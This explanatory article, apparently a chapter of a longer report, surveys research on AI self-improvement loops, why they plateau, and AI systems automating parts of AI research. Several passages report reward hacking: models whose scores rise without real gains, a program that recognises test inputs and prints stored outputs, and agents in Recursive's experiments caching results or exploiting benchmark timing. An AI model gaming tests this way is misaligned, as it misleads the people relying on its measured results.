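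If a model's answers improve faster than its ability to grade them, its grades will eventually stop being good enough to improve the answers further. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges the quality of its own judgments. This trains the model's grading directly, but the final judgment still comes from the same model.

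### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues, the model also writes the problems. Each one involves a short program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles every number in a list, the input [1, 2] and the output [2, 4]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The model invents the program and the input, and Python, the programming language, runs the program to get the correct output. Python also checks the solutions, so the model doesn't grade its own answers.

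One model both sets problems and solves them, and it earns a reward for each. As a solver, it scores 1 for a correct answer. As a setter, it scores 0 if it always or never solves the problem, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate. For example, the setter earns 0.875 for a problem the model solves in one try out of eight, but only 0.125 for one it solves in seven out of eight. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for problems the model rarely solves, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

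People provided Python, the three types of task, some safety and validity checks, and one starter program, which returns its input unchanged. "Zero" therefore refers only to the data for this stage of training. The underlying Qwen2.5 models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

The 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it practised only on code. The average gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests close to the practice problems, the smallest model levelled off at around 200 training steps, while the 7-billion and 14-billion models kept improving.

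Python can't check a word problem, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, so the model supplies both the questions and the answers it trains on. For the four attempts at 47 + 38 above, 85 would win the vote. But if the model usually failed to carry the 1, 75 would win, and training would reinforce the mistake.

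The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers match the most common one. In each round it wrote 8,000 questions, and a filter kept only those where three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agreed. People still chose the subject, wrote the Challenger's instructions and set the filter.

A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on average across seven mathematics tests in three rounds, but its score fell sharply in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. The vote also became less reliable as the questions got harder. When the researchers checked the voted answers against GPT-4o, 79% agreed in the first round and 63% in the third. Wrong answers from the vote don't seem to fully explain the drop in scores, and Huang and colleagues also suspect model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety.

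These experiments started from much better models than STaR did. Before any self-training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved about 88% of the grade-school problems on which STaR had reached 10.7%. Final scores from different years are therefore weak evidence of which loop works better.

### Models that write their own lessons

In all the methods described so far, people decide how a model's output becomes an update. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model make part of that decision. In their method, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit" containing training data for itself and sometimes settings, such as the number of passes over the data. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but SEAL allows only data and settings.

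SEAL has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains on a self-edit and takes a test. The outer loop reinforces the self-edits that led to better test results. Over time, the model learns how to write useful self-edits, rather than the content of any one self-edit.

In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters read a short passage and wrote down what followed from it. It trained on these notes and then answered questions without seeing the passage. After training on the passage alone, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. With its own notes, it scored 39.7% before any outer-loop training and 47.0% afterwards. With notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it scored 46.3%. SEAL's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds of the outer loop, and further rounds added little.

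In the other experiment, which used simple visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers tested only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with good settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

SEAL also has practical problems. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because it involves training a model and then examining it. With 50 passages and five self-edits for each, one round would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. The model also gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. People have to supply the passages and the exam questions, so SEAL can't train on a library of texts without that preparation.

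### Longer loops in 2026

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful successor to R-Zero for judging how long such loops can last. It keeps R-Zero's Challenger and Solver but adds a Judge, which scores the answers and trains alongside them. This lets the loop cover writing and advice as well as mathematics.

Chu and colleagues trained the Judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models made it. Learning from its own scores would have reinforced the Judge's biases. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to sub-questions should also be better than one the Solver wrote in one go.

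The researchers checked these assumptions using Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. The Solver beat the Challenger in 88% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later, as the problems became harder. The assembled answers won only 21% of the time in the first round, so those pairs initially trained the Judge mostly to prefer the worse answer. Later they won 70% to 80% of the time. The method seems to work partly because the pairs with assembled answers become reliable as the Solver-Challenger pairs become less so.

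J-Zero improved through all ten rounds the researchers ran. In the same tests, R-Zero and a related method called G-Zero both peaked after two. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones.

Most of that improvement, though, came from a good judge trained outside the loop. The Judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had already trained to predict preferences. When Chu and colleagues kept that Judge fixed, the model still gained 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tests and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones, but it levelled off after about three rounds. Training the Judge as well let the model keep improving. The researchers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so whether a frontier model would also improve for ten rounds is an open question.

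Other papers change different parts of the loop. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the setter-and-solver arrangement to models that get outside information from a search engine. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to R-Zero. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) has a fixed model rewrite problems until they suit the solver, instead of training a problem-setter. An experiment in *Absolute Zero* makes this approach plausible, since training only the solver lowered performance by just 1.4 points.

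The published results don't support a ranking of these methods. *StudyBench* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose their own training data when they test such systems, which makes it hard to compare different families of methods fairly.

### What the labs do with model-written data

There is less public evidence about frontier labs. The clearest case is DeepSeek, which retrained R1 on a selection of the model's own answers. Zhao and colleagues trace the same idea from STaR to OpenAI's o1, which they count among the first systems to use it at scale. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's constitutional AI uses the model's criticisms and rewritten answers to train a reward model, which then stays fixed. Anthropic also uses Claude to generate training data, according to its prospectus. These accounts show that labs train models on model output, but not how much of a current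 model's training data other models wrote.

Labs have a good reason to want more training data generated by models. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that frontier models will have trained on all public human-written text by 2028. The methods above mostly help after pretraining, when a model needs far less text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) aim to extend self-play to pretraining. One part of their system searches for computer programs that generate useful training data, and another part learns from that data. Neither part trains on human text. The researchers call the system an initial proof of concept, so it can't yet replace the text labs usually train on.

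All these loops depend on quick scoring. A computer can check a sum instantly and run a short program almost as fast, while SEAL's 45 seconds counts as slow. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that to score an idea for a better way of building models, a lab has to train a model with it. The paper proposes a method that learns mainly from predicted gains and uses a small number of real training runs to correct the predictions. If those predictions are good enough, a model could train itself in AI research much as R-Zero does in mathematics. Otherwise, it would need a training run to learn from each idea.

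## Why does training on self-made data often level off?

The loops described above raised scores, but many of them stalled within a few rounds. The gains seem surprising because everything a model writes comes from numbers it already stores, and a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that reworking that output can't add information the model lacks. The usual explanation for the gains also explains a good part of the stalling.

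### Producing and checking

Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it equals 89 × 97. If a model is also better at checking answers than producing them, the answers it approves will be better on average than those it usually gives.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage and named it the generation-verification gap:

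$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy of the answers that pass the check}-\text{accuracy of all the answers}$$

If the gap is zero, the answers a model approves are no better than the rest, so training on them is pointless. The researchers had open models answer each question 128 times and then grade their own answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, even though they got some of the problems right, while larger models had one. Under some ways of checking, the gap also grew with pretraining compute when the researchers measured it as a share of the room left for improvement. Bigger models should therefore gain more from self-training.

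But when Song and colleagues repeated the loop on grade-school word problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for models with 72 billion parameters as for those with 7 billion. Part of the two smaller models' improvement in the first round came only from learning the answer format the test required. J-Zero, which had a ready-made judge, kept improving for ten rounds, so the limit isn't always two or three.

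Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains from self-training as "sharpening". A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and picking the most likely next word at each step may not produce the most likely complete answer. Searching for that answer can take impractically long, but calculating the probability of a given answer is quick. The researchers had models write 50 answers and kept the one with the highest total probability, which often beat the answer from picking the most likely word each time. Training on answers chosen this way gives the model some of the benefit without the search. On this account, self-training uses extra computation to make the model's existing knowledge easier to get at, but creates no new information.

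In the simplest version of sharpening, all the scores come from the starting model's own probabilities, so training stops helping once the model reliably gives the highest-scoring answer. The starting model also needs "coverage", meaning it must already give good answers a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can get around the need for coverage, but it can't get around the limit set by the scores.

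### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its checker passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones pass, so the kept data are 75% right. If training makes the model exactly as accurate as those data, the data kept after a second round with the same checker will be 93% right. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), so even a mediocre checker would soon make the model nearly perfect.

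This works only because the checker's errors are random. Suppose instead that all the wrong answers contain the same mistake, such as a forgotten carry, and that the checker always accepts it. Then 36 right answers and 60 wrong ones pass, and the share of right answers falls to 37.5%. A realistic case probably lies in between. In the middle column below, the checker always accepts a mistake found in 10 of the 60 wrong answers, and catches the other 50 at the usual rate.

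| After round | Random errors only | 10 of the 60 wrong answers always pass | All 60 wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% right | 40% right | 40% right |
| 1 | 75% | 64% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 93% | 73% | 35% |
| 3 | 98% | 74% | 33% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 70% | 28% |

The middle column shows fast progress, a plateau, then a slow decline, much like the published results. The filter removes the ordinary errors first, leaving the one mistake it can't detect, which passes slightly more often than right answers do. The share of answers that the checker accepts rises every round, from 56% at the start to 93% after the fifth, so anyone who watched only that number would think the model was still improving.

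When a model's score rises but its answers don't get better, this is called gaming the score, or reward hacking. It requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A model that grades its own work is especially prone to it, since it may well overlook the same mistakes that it makes. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. They also ran knockout tournaments between answers. Each round generally helped less than the one before, because more and more of the surviving answers had won through the checker's errors.

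When different models were paired, a stronger checker widened the gap, but a stronger answerer narrowed it because its errors are harder to spot. This is the study's most awkward result for recursive self-improvement, since it implies that a fixed checker becomes less useful as the model it checks improves. Combining checks helps a little. For a 72-billion-parameter model, keeping only answers that passed three different checks gave a gap of 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check.

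Automatic tests can fail in the same way. A model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test inputs and prints stored results. People can add more tests, but they have to notice the problem first.

### Model collapse

Without a checker, a loop can go wrong quickly. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, on a standard collection of text, then had it write continuations of every passage. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture. After nine generations, the continuation of the same passage was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

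In model collapse, which may also have hurt R-Zero, a model trained on generated data loses rare things first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions some unusual fact. A sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing that fact, and a model that learns only from the sample can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues show that, in a simplified mathematical version, the process always ends with the model repeating a single output forever.

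That result alarmed people partly because the web, where labs get much of their data, is filling up with model-written text. But in the same experiment, mixing in a random 10% of the original data at each generation led to only minor losses. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping all the old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

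A proof for a simple linear model shows why. If each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the original data and all earlier rounds dilute each new batch, and the added errors shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a series whose sum never exceeds 1.65. Generating ever more synthetic data while discarding the originals slows the growth of errors but doesn't stop it. Accumulating data worked less well for one type of image model, whose errors still rose slowly as details such as glasses vanished from the faces it generated.

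The "real" data in that experiment were also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories. A fixed body of text from outside the loop protected the later models, and that text didn't have to come from people.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) still cite collapse as an obstacle to self-improvement, pointing to a result that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can trigger it. Their disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is partly about what collapse means. In the result Zhang and colleagues cite, it means that adding more data stops helping, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean errors that keep growing. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) sensibly summarizes earlier work as showing that the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data the lab keeps and how the amount of training data changes over time.

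Checking self-made data can do more than prevent decline. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that in experiments, verified synthetic data can substantially outperform unverified data, and in some settings even the full human-written set. But *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that selecting data against a small, unrepresentative sample removes variety and pushes the model towards collapse. Labs can keep their old data and filter the new, so collapse is a weak reason to expect self-training to fail, although keeping a model's errors level doesn't improve it.

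### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Reinforcement learning with a perfect checker avoids most of these problems, and there the dispute is about what the model gains. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each attempt:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 128 attempts. Suppose there are two such problems, and training raises the chance per attempt to 60% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. The model is now better with one attempt per problem, since its average score rises from 2% to 30%, but worse with 128 attempts, since its average score falls from 92% to 50%.

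Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, code and visual puzzles. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models, the versions from before that training, solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The extra successes seem to come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

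In the same study, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did widen that range. But this is of limited use for recursive self-improvement, because the best model has no stronger model to learn from.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a training run typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem therefore can't raise pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, but it can make the model lose alternative solutions. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

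Despite that decline, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is surprising because those problems provided no correct solutions to imitate. Presumably, making the failed approaches less likely made others more likely.

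The other reply is that researchers stopped too early or explored too little. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, made steady gains from reinforcement learning before levelling off at around 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the stalled model and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, and its mathematics scores started rising again. They argue that some apparent limits come from the training recipe, not from reinforcement learning itself. The renewed gains make the early plateaus poor evidence of a hard ceiling, though they don't prove that the model found new kinds of reasoning.

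Controlled experiments help explain this because researchers know exactly what the model learned beforehand. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in a made-up number system, one by working forwards, one by working backwards and one by using both methods. All three started at about 80% accuracy. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the version that knew both methods to at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%, and neither developed the missing method. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on mathematics problems that need a new strategy.

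Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that seem to appear only during reinforcement learning.

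Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no general answer, which seems right. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning makes it do so more often. If the model has all the component skills but never combines them successfully, there is no success to reward, and Qu's small models failed to improve in this case. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. If a component skill is missing, the model needs other training first.

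Even if training only amplifies solutions a model can already produce, the gain can be important. A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts is worthless to most users, but a model that produces it every time can use it as one step in a longer problem, where new rare successes may come within reach. AlphaGo Zero got from random play to superhuman play by this sort of process, so reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to what a model could do at the start. Most of the experiments on language models used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how far a frontier lab could push the method with far more compute.

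The loss of variety still matters, because a search through many attempts depends on rare but correct ideas. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating the preservation of these ideas as a separate goal from making common solutions reliable. A lab that optimises only the single-attempt score could be losing the ideas it needs for its next round of training.

### The argument for a threshold of self-reference

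Zhang and colleagues propose a deeper reason for the plateaus. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who noticed in the 1940s that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He concluded that machines above a critical level of complexity can build others at least as complex as themselves. His design for such a machine had a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of the whole.

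For AI, Zhang and colleagues replace the blueprint with introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate its own workings. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor. They conjecture that only systems with this structure can keep improving themselves without outside help. Current models have at best "quasi-introspection". They can estimate whether they can answer a question, but they can't inspect their own parameters, which are far too large to fit in the text they can process at once.

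The mathematics is more secure than its application to AI. Under the relevant theorem, a *self-contained* program needs a full description of itself to deliberately rewrite every part of itself. An AI lab is not self-contained. The weights and training code sit in files, and an agent can change a copy, train it and see whether it does better, without simulating anything internally. Evolution works that way too, and von Neumann's machines could evolve through random changes to their blueprints. AlphaGo Zero also improved without a model of its own workings.

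Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee better performance. They offer no way to measure it and ran no experiments of their own. Unreliable checking is a simpler explanation for the plateaus they cite as evidence. Better self-knowledge might still help a model choose promising changes, so it could speed up the loop without being required for it.

A more practical point in their paper is that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. However well a self-improving system understands itself, it therefore has to rely on limited tests, and it keeps any flaws those tests miss.

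### Where checking is expensive

For some tasks, checking an answer is almost as hard as producing one. Song and colleagues gave models 3,610 trivia-style factual questions. The largest model got 41% of them right, and filtering its own answers improved that by less than one percentage point. A model that never learned when a treaty came into force can't distinguish the right date from a plausible wrong one, however long it reasons, unless it looks the date up.

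On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers. One of them solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers raised that to 26%. Smaller models couldn't check the grids reliably, but a short computer program could do it without error. A lab could therefore fix that loop just by replacing the checker. This is why the most successful loops use a proof checker, a code interpreter or the rules of a game.

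Self-training can improve a model a lot in fields where an outside check is easy to run and hard to game, which include much of mathematics and programming. In other fields, the model needs new information from experiments or people, and can improve only as fast as that information arrives. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can measure in seconds whether new code is faster, but testing a new pretraining method takes a training run.

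## How much of AI research can AI already do?

A lab can get a better model by improving the code, training methods and experiments that produce it. AI systems now do parts of this work, mostly by trying many changes and keeping those that score well. They do this very well when a computer can score the results, but they are much worse at work that requires deciding what is worth trying.

### Proof or trial

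A program that rewrites itself needs a way to tell whether a rewrite helps, because a bad one could damage its ability to make further rewrites. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its goal. A typical goal is to maximise expected future reward:

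$$u(s,\mathit{Env})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,\mathit{Env}\Big]$$

- $s$ is the machine's current state, which includes its program, and $\mathit{Env}$ is the state of its surroundings.
- $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}$ is the average over everything that might happen, given what the machine knows.

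The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher $u$ than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code allows the machine to find a better rewrite later, so it switches only when it has proved that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber showed that every switch is therefore the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

However, the machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time also misses proofs that take too long to find. For language models, trying to prove that a change will help is hopeless anyway. An extra tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, and the only known way to find out is to try it.

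### One search loop, step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. A coding agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites this surrounding code, while the model itself stays fixed. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software, the loop goes as follows:

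1. An archive starts out with a single agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.
2. The search program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
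5. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent, and the loop returns to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were sensible but unspectacular, such as opening part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because the best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored below their own parents.

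In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so the better agents it produced never got to improve anything. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Better agents therefore seem to have been better at improving agents, which is what the stricter definitions of recursive self-improvement require. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that had played no part in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

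But the loop couldn't change the model, the rules for choosing parents or the test, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Models have since saturated SWE-bench, as Anthropic pointed out in June 2026. Building better models seems to have achieved more than this kind of search could.

Later systems relax some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, since a mediocre agent can lead to excellent ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed.

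### AlphaEvolve and Google's own code

Google DeepMind uses AlphaEvolve to run a similar search on code that matters to its business. People give AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and an automatic way of scoring programs. A fast Gemini model then proposes a wide range of changes, a stronger one adds better ones, and the search builds on the more promising programs.

One search found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, the main kind of arithmetic in AI models. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Another search produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, that rule had been recovering about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power for more than a year.

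Gemini models sped up the training of Gemini models by 1%, which is a real but tiny case of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. If algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would take around 110 savings of 1% to match a single year's progress. Saving 0.7% of Google's computing power is worth a lot of money, but it is a one-time gain in efficiency.

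AlphaEvolve also saves engineers' time, which may matter more because they can then attempt more improvements. In 2025, Google DeepMind said that optimising such an operation took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. The company's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google DeepMind's AI chips. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that used to take people months.

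A search can save more when the existing code is less optimized. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain was larger than Gemini's, presumably because Google's engineers had already optimized Gemini much more thoroughly. All these figures come from Google, which now sells access to AlphaEvolve.

### Small training runs as a test bed

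A full pretraining run is too expensive for trial and error, so most experiments on automated AI research use very small models. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. The agent tries to lower the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. According to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, each version of the code runs for five minutes on a GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. This limits the agent to 12 attempts an hour, or 288 a day.

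This makes feedback almost as quick as in the self-training loops, but a change that helps in a five-minute run may be useless in one that lasts months. According to Mint, John Thickstun told the Associated Press that past attempts had brought only minor improvements, with Karpathy's as the example.

Recursive, the start-up that raised $650 million in May 2026, took up Karpathy's challenge along with two others. Richard Socher's claim that its system can "outperform years of human optimization" rests on these three results, which Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* set out in June:

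- On Karpathy's task, the system lowered the best loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109, or equivalently reached the old loss 1.3 times as fast.
- In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, it cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- On SOL-ExecBench, which is about speeding up the small programs that run on GPUs, it scored 0.754 and closed 18% of the remaining gap to the top score, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*.

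These are good results for a company that was a few months old, but the claim somewhat overstates them. People had been competing in the speedrun for two years, and Recursive's system improved the final record by 2.8%. If it started from the best published code, as contestants usually can, it built on all the earlier improvements. Amazon also describes one of the earlier records as a joint effort by people and AI.

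Recursive chose these tasks partly because they have clear measures, little random variation, and scoring that it could make hard to cheat. It still had to deal with cheating on all three. Some programs stored their outputs for reuse or exploited the way the benchmark measured time, so the company kept adding stricter checks. Most AI research has no scoring program to tighten in this way.

In a larger experiment, the AI company Prime Intellect compared 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the winning methods. They started from code that needs 3,290 steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. In the table, 100% would mean matching that record.

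| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to methods in the literature. The models differed mostly in how well they ran experiments. Weaker ones gave up on an idea after a single unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. The better models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the code had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs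 of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

So part of what people call research taste may be patience and good statistics, and newer models have clearly improved at both. The comparison is noisy, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and extended the best one. The company also doesn't strongly believe that methods from such a small contest would help train a real model.

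### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Anthropic tests how much each model it releases can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

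Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean Claude could speed up its successor's training 52-fold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and a frontier lab's real training code is already efficient. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up on the same task is more informative, because it shows that within a year Claude went from doing worse than a skilled person given an afternoon to doing far better.

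In a more ambitious experiment, several Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. This could matter if people one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic measured success as

$$\text{share of the gap recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

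The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4%, and recovering 23% would mean 64.6%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two people working normal hours would put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had around ten times as much working time, but a lab could easily afford that at this price.

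The caveats weaken the result more than the difference in hours does. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and a method that works only on small models isn't much use to a lab. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is more than the Darwin Gödel Machine or AlphaEvolve had to do, but they always had a score to improve.

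Anthropic's third test comes closer to measuring judgement. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, had taken a detour. Various Claude models suggested a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

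The researcher had chosen badly at all 129 moments, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would beat the researchers overall only if the researchers chose badly at more than about two thirds of such moments, which seems unlikely at a leading lab. The test is fairer as a comparison between models, and a rise from 51% to 64% in five months is decent progress. That comparison still depends on a Claude model being a fair judge of other Claude models.

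### Writing a whole paper

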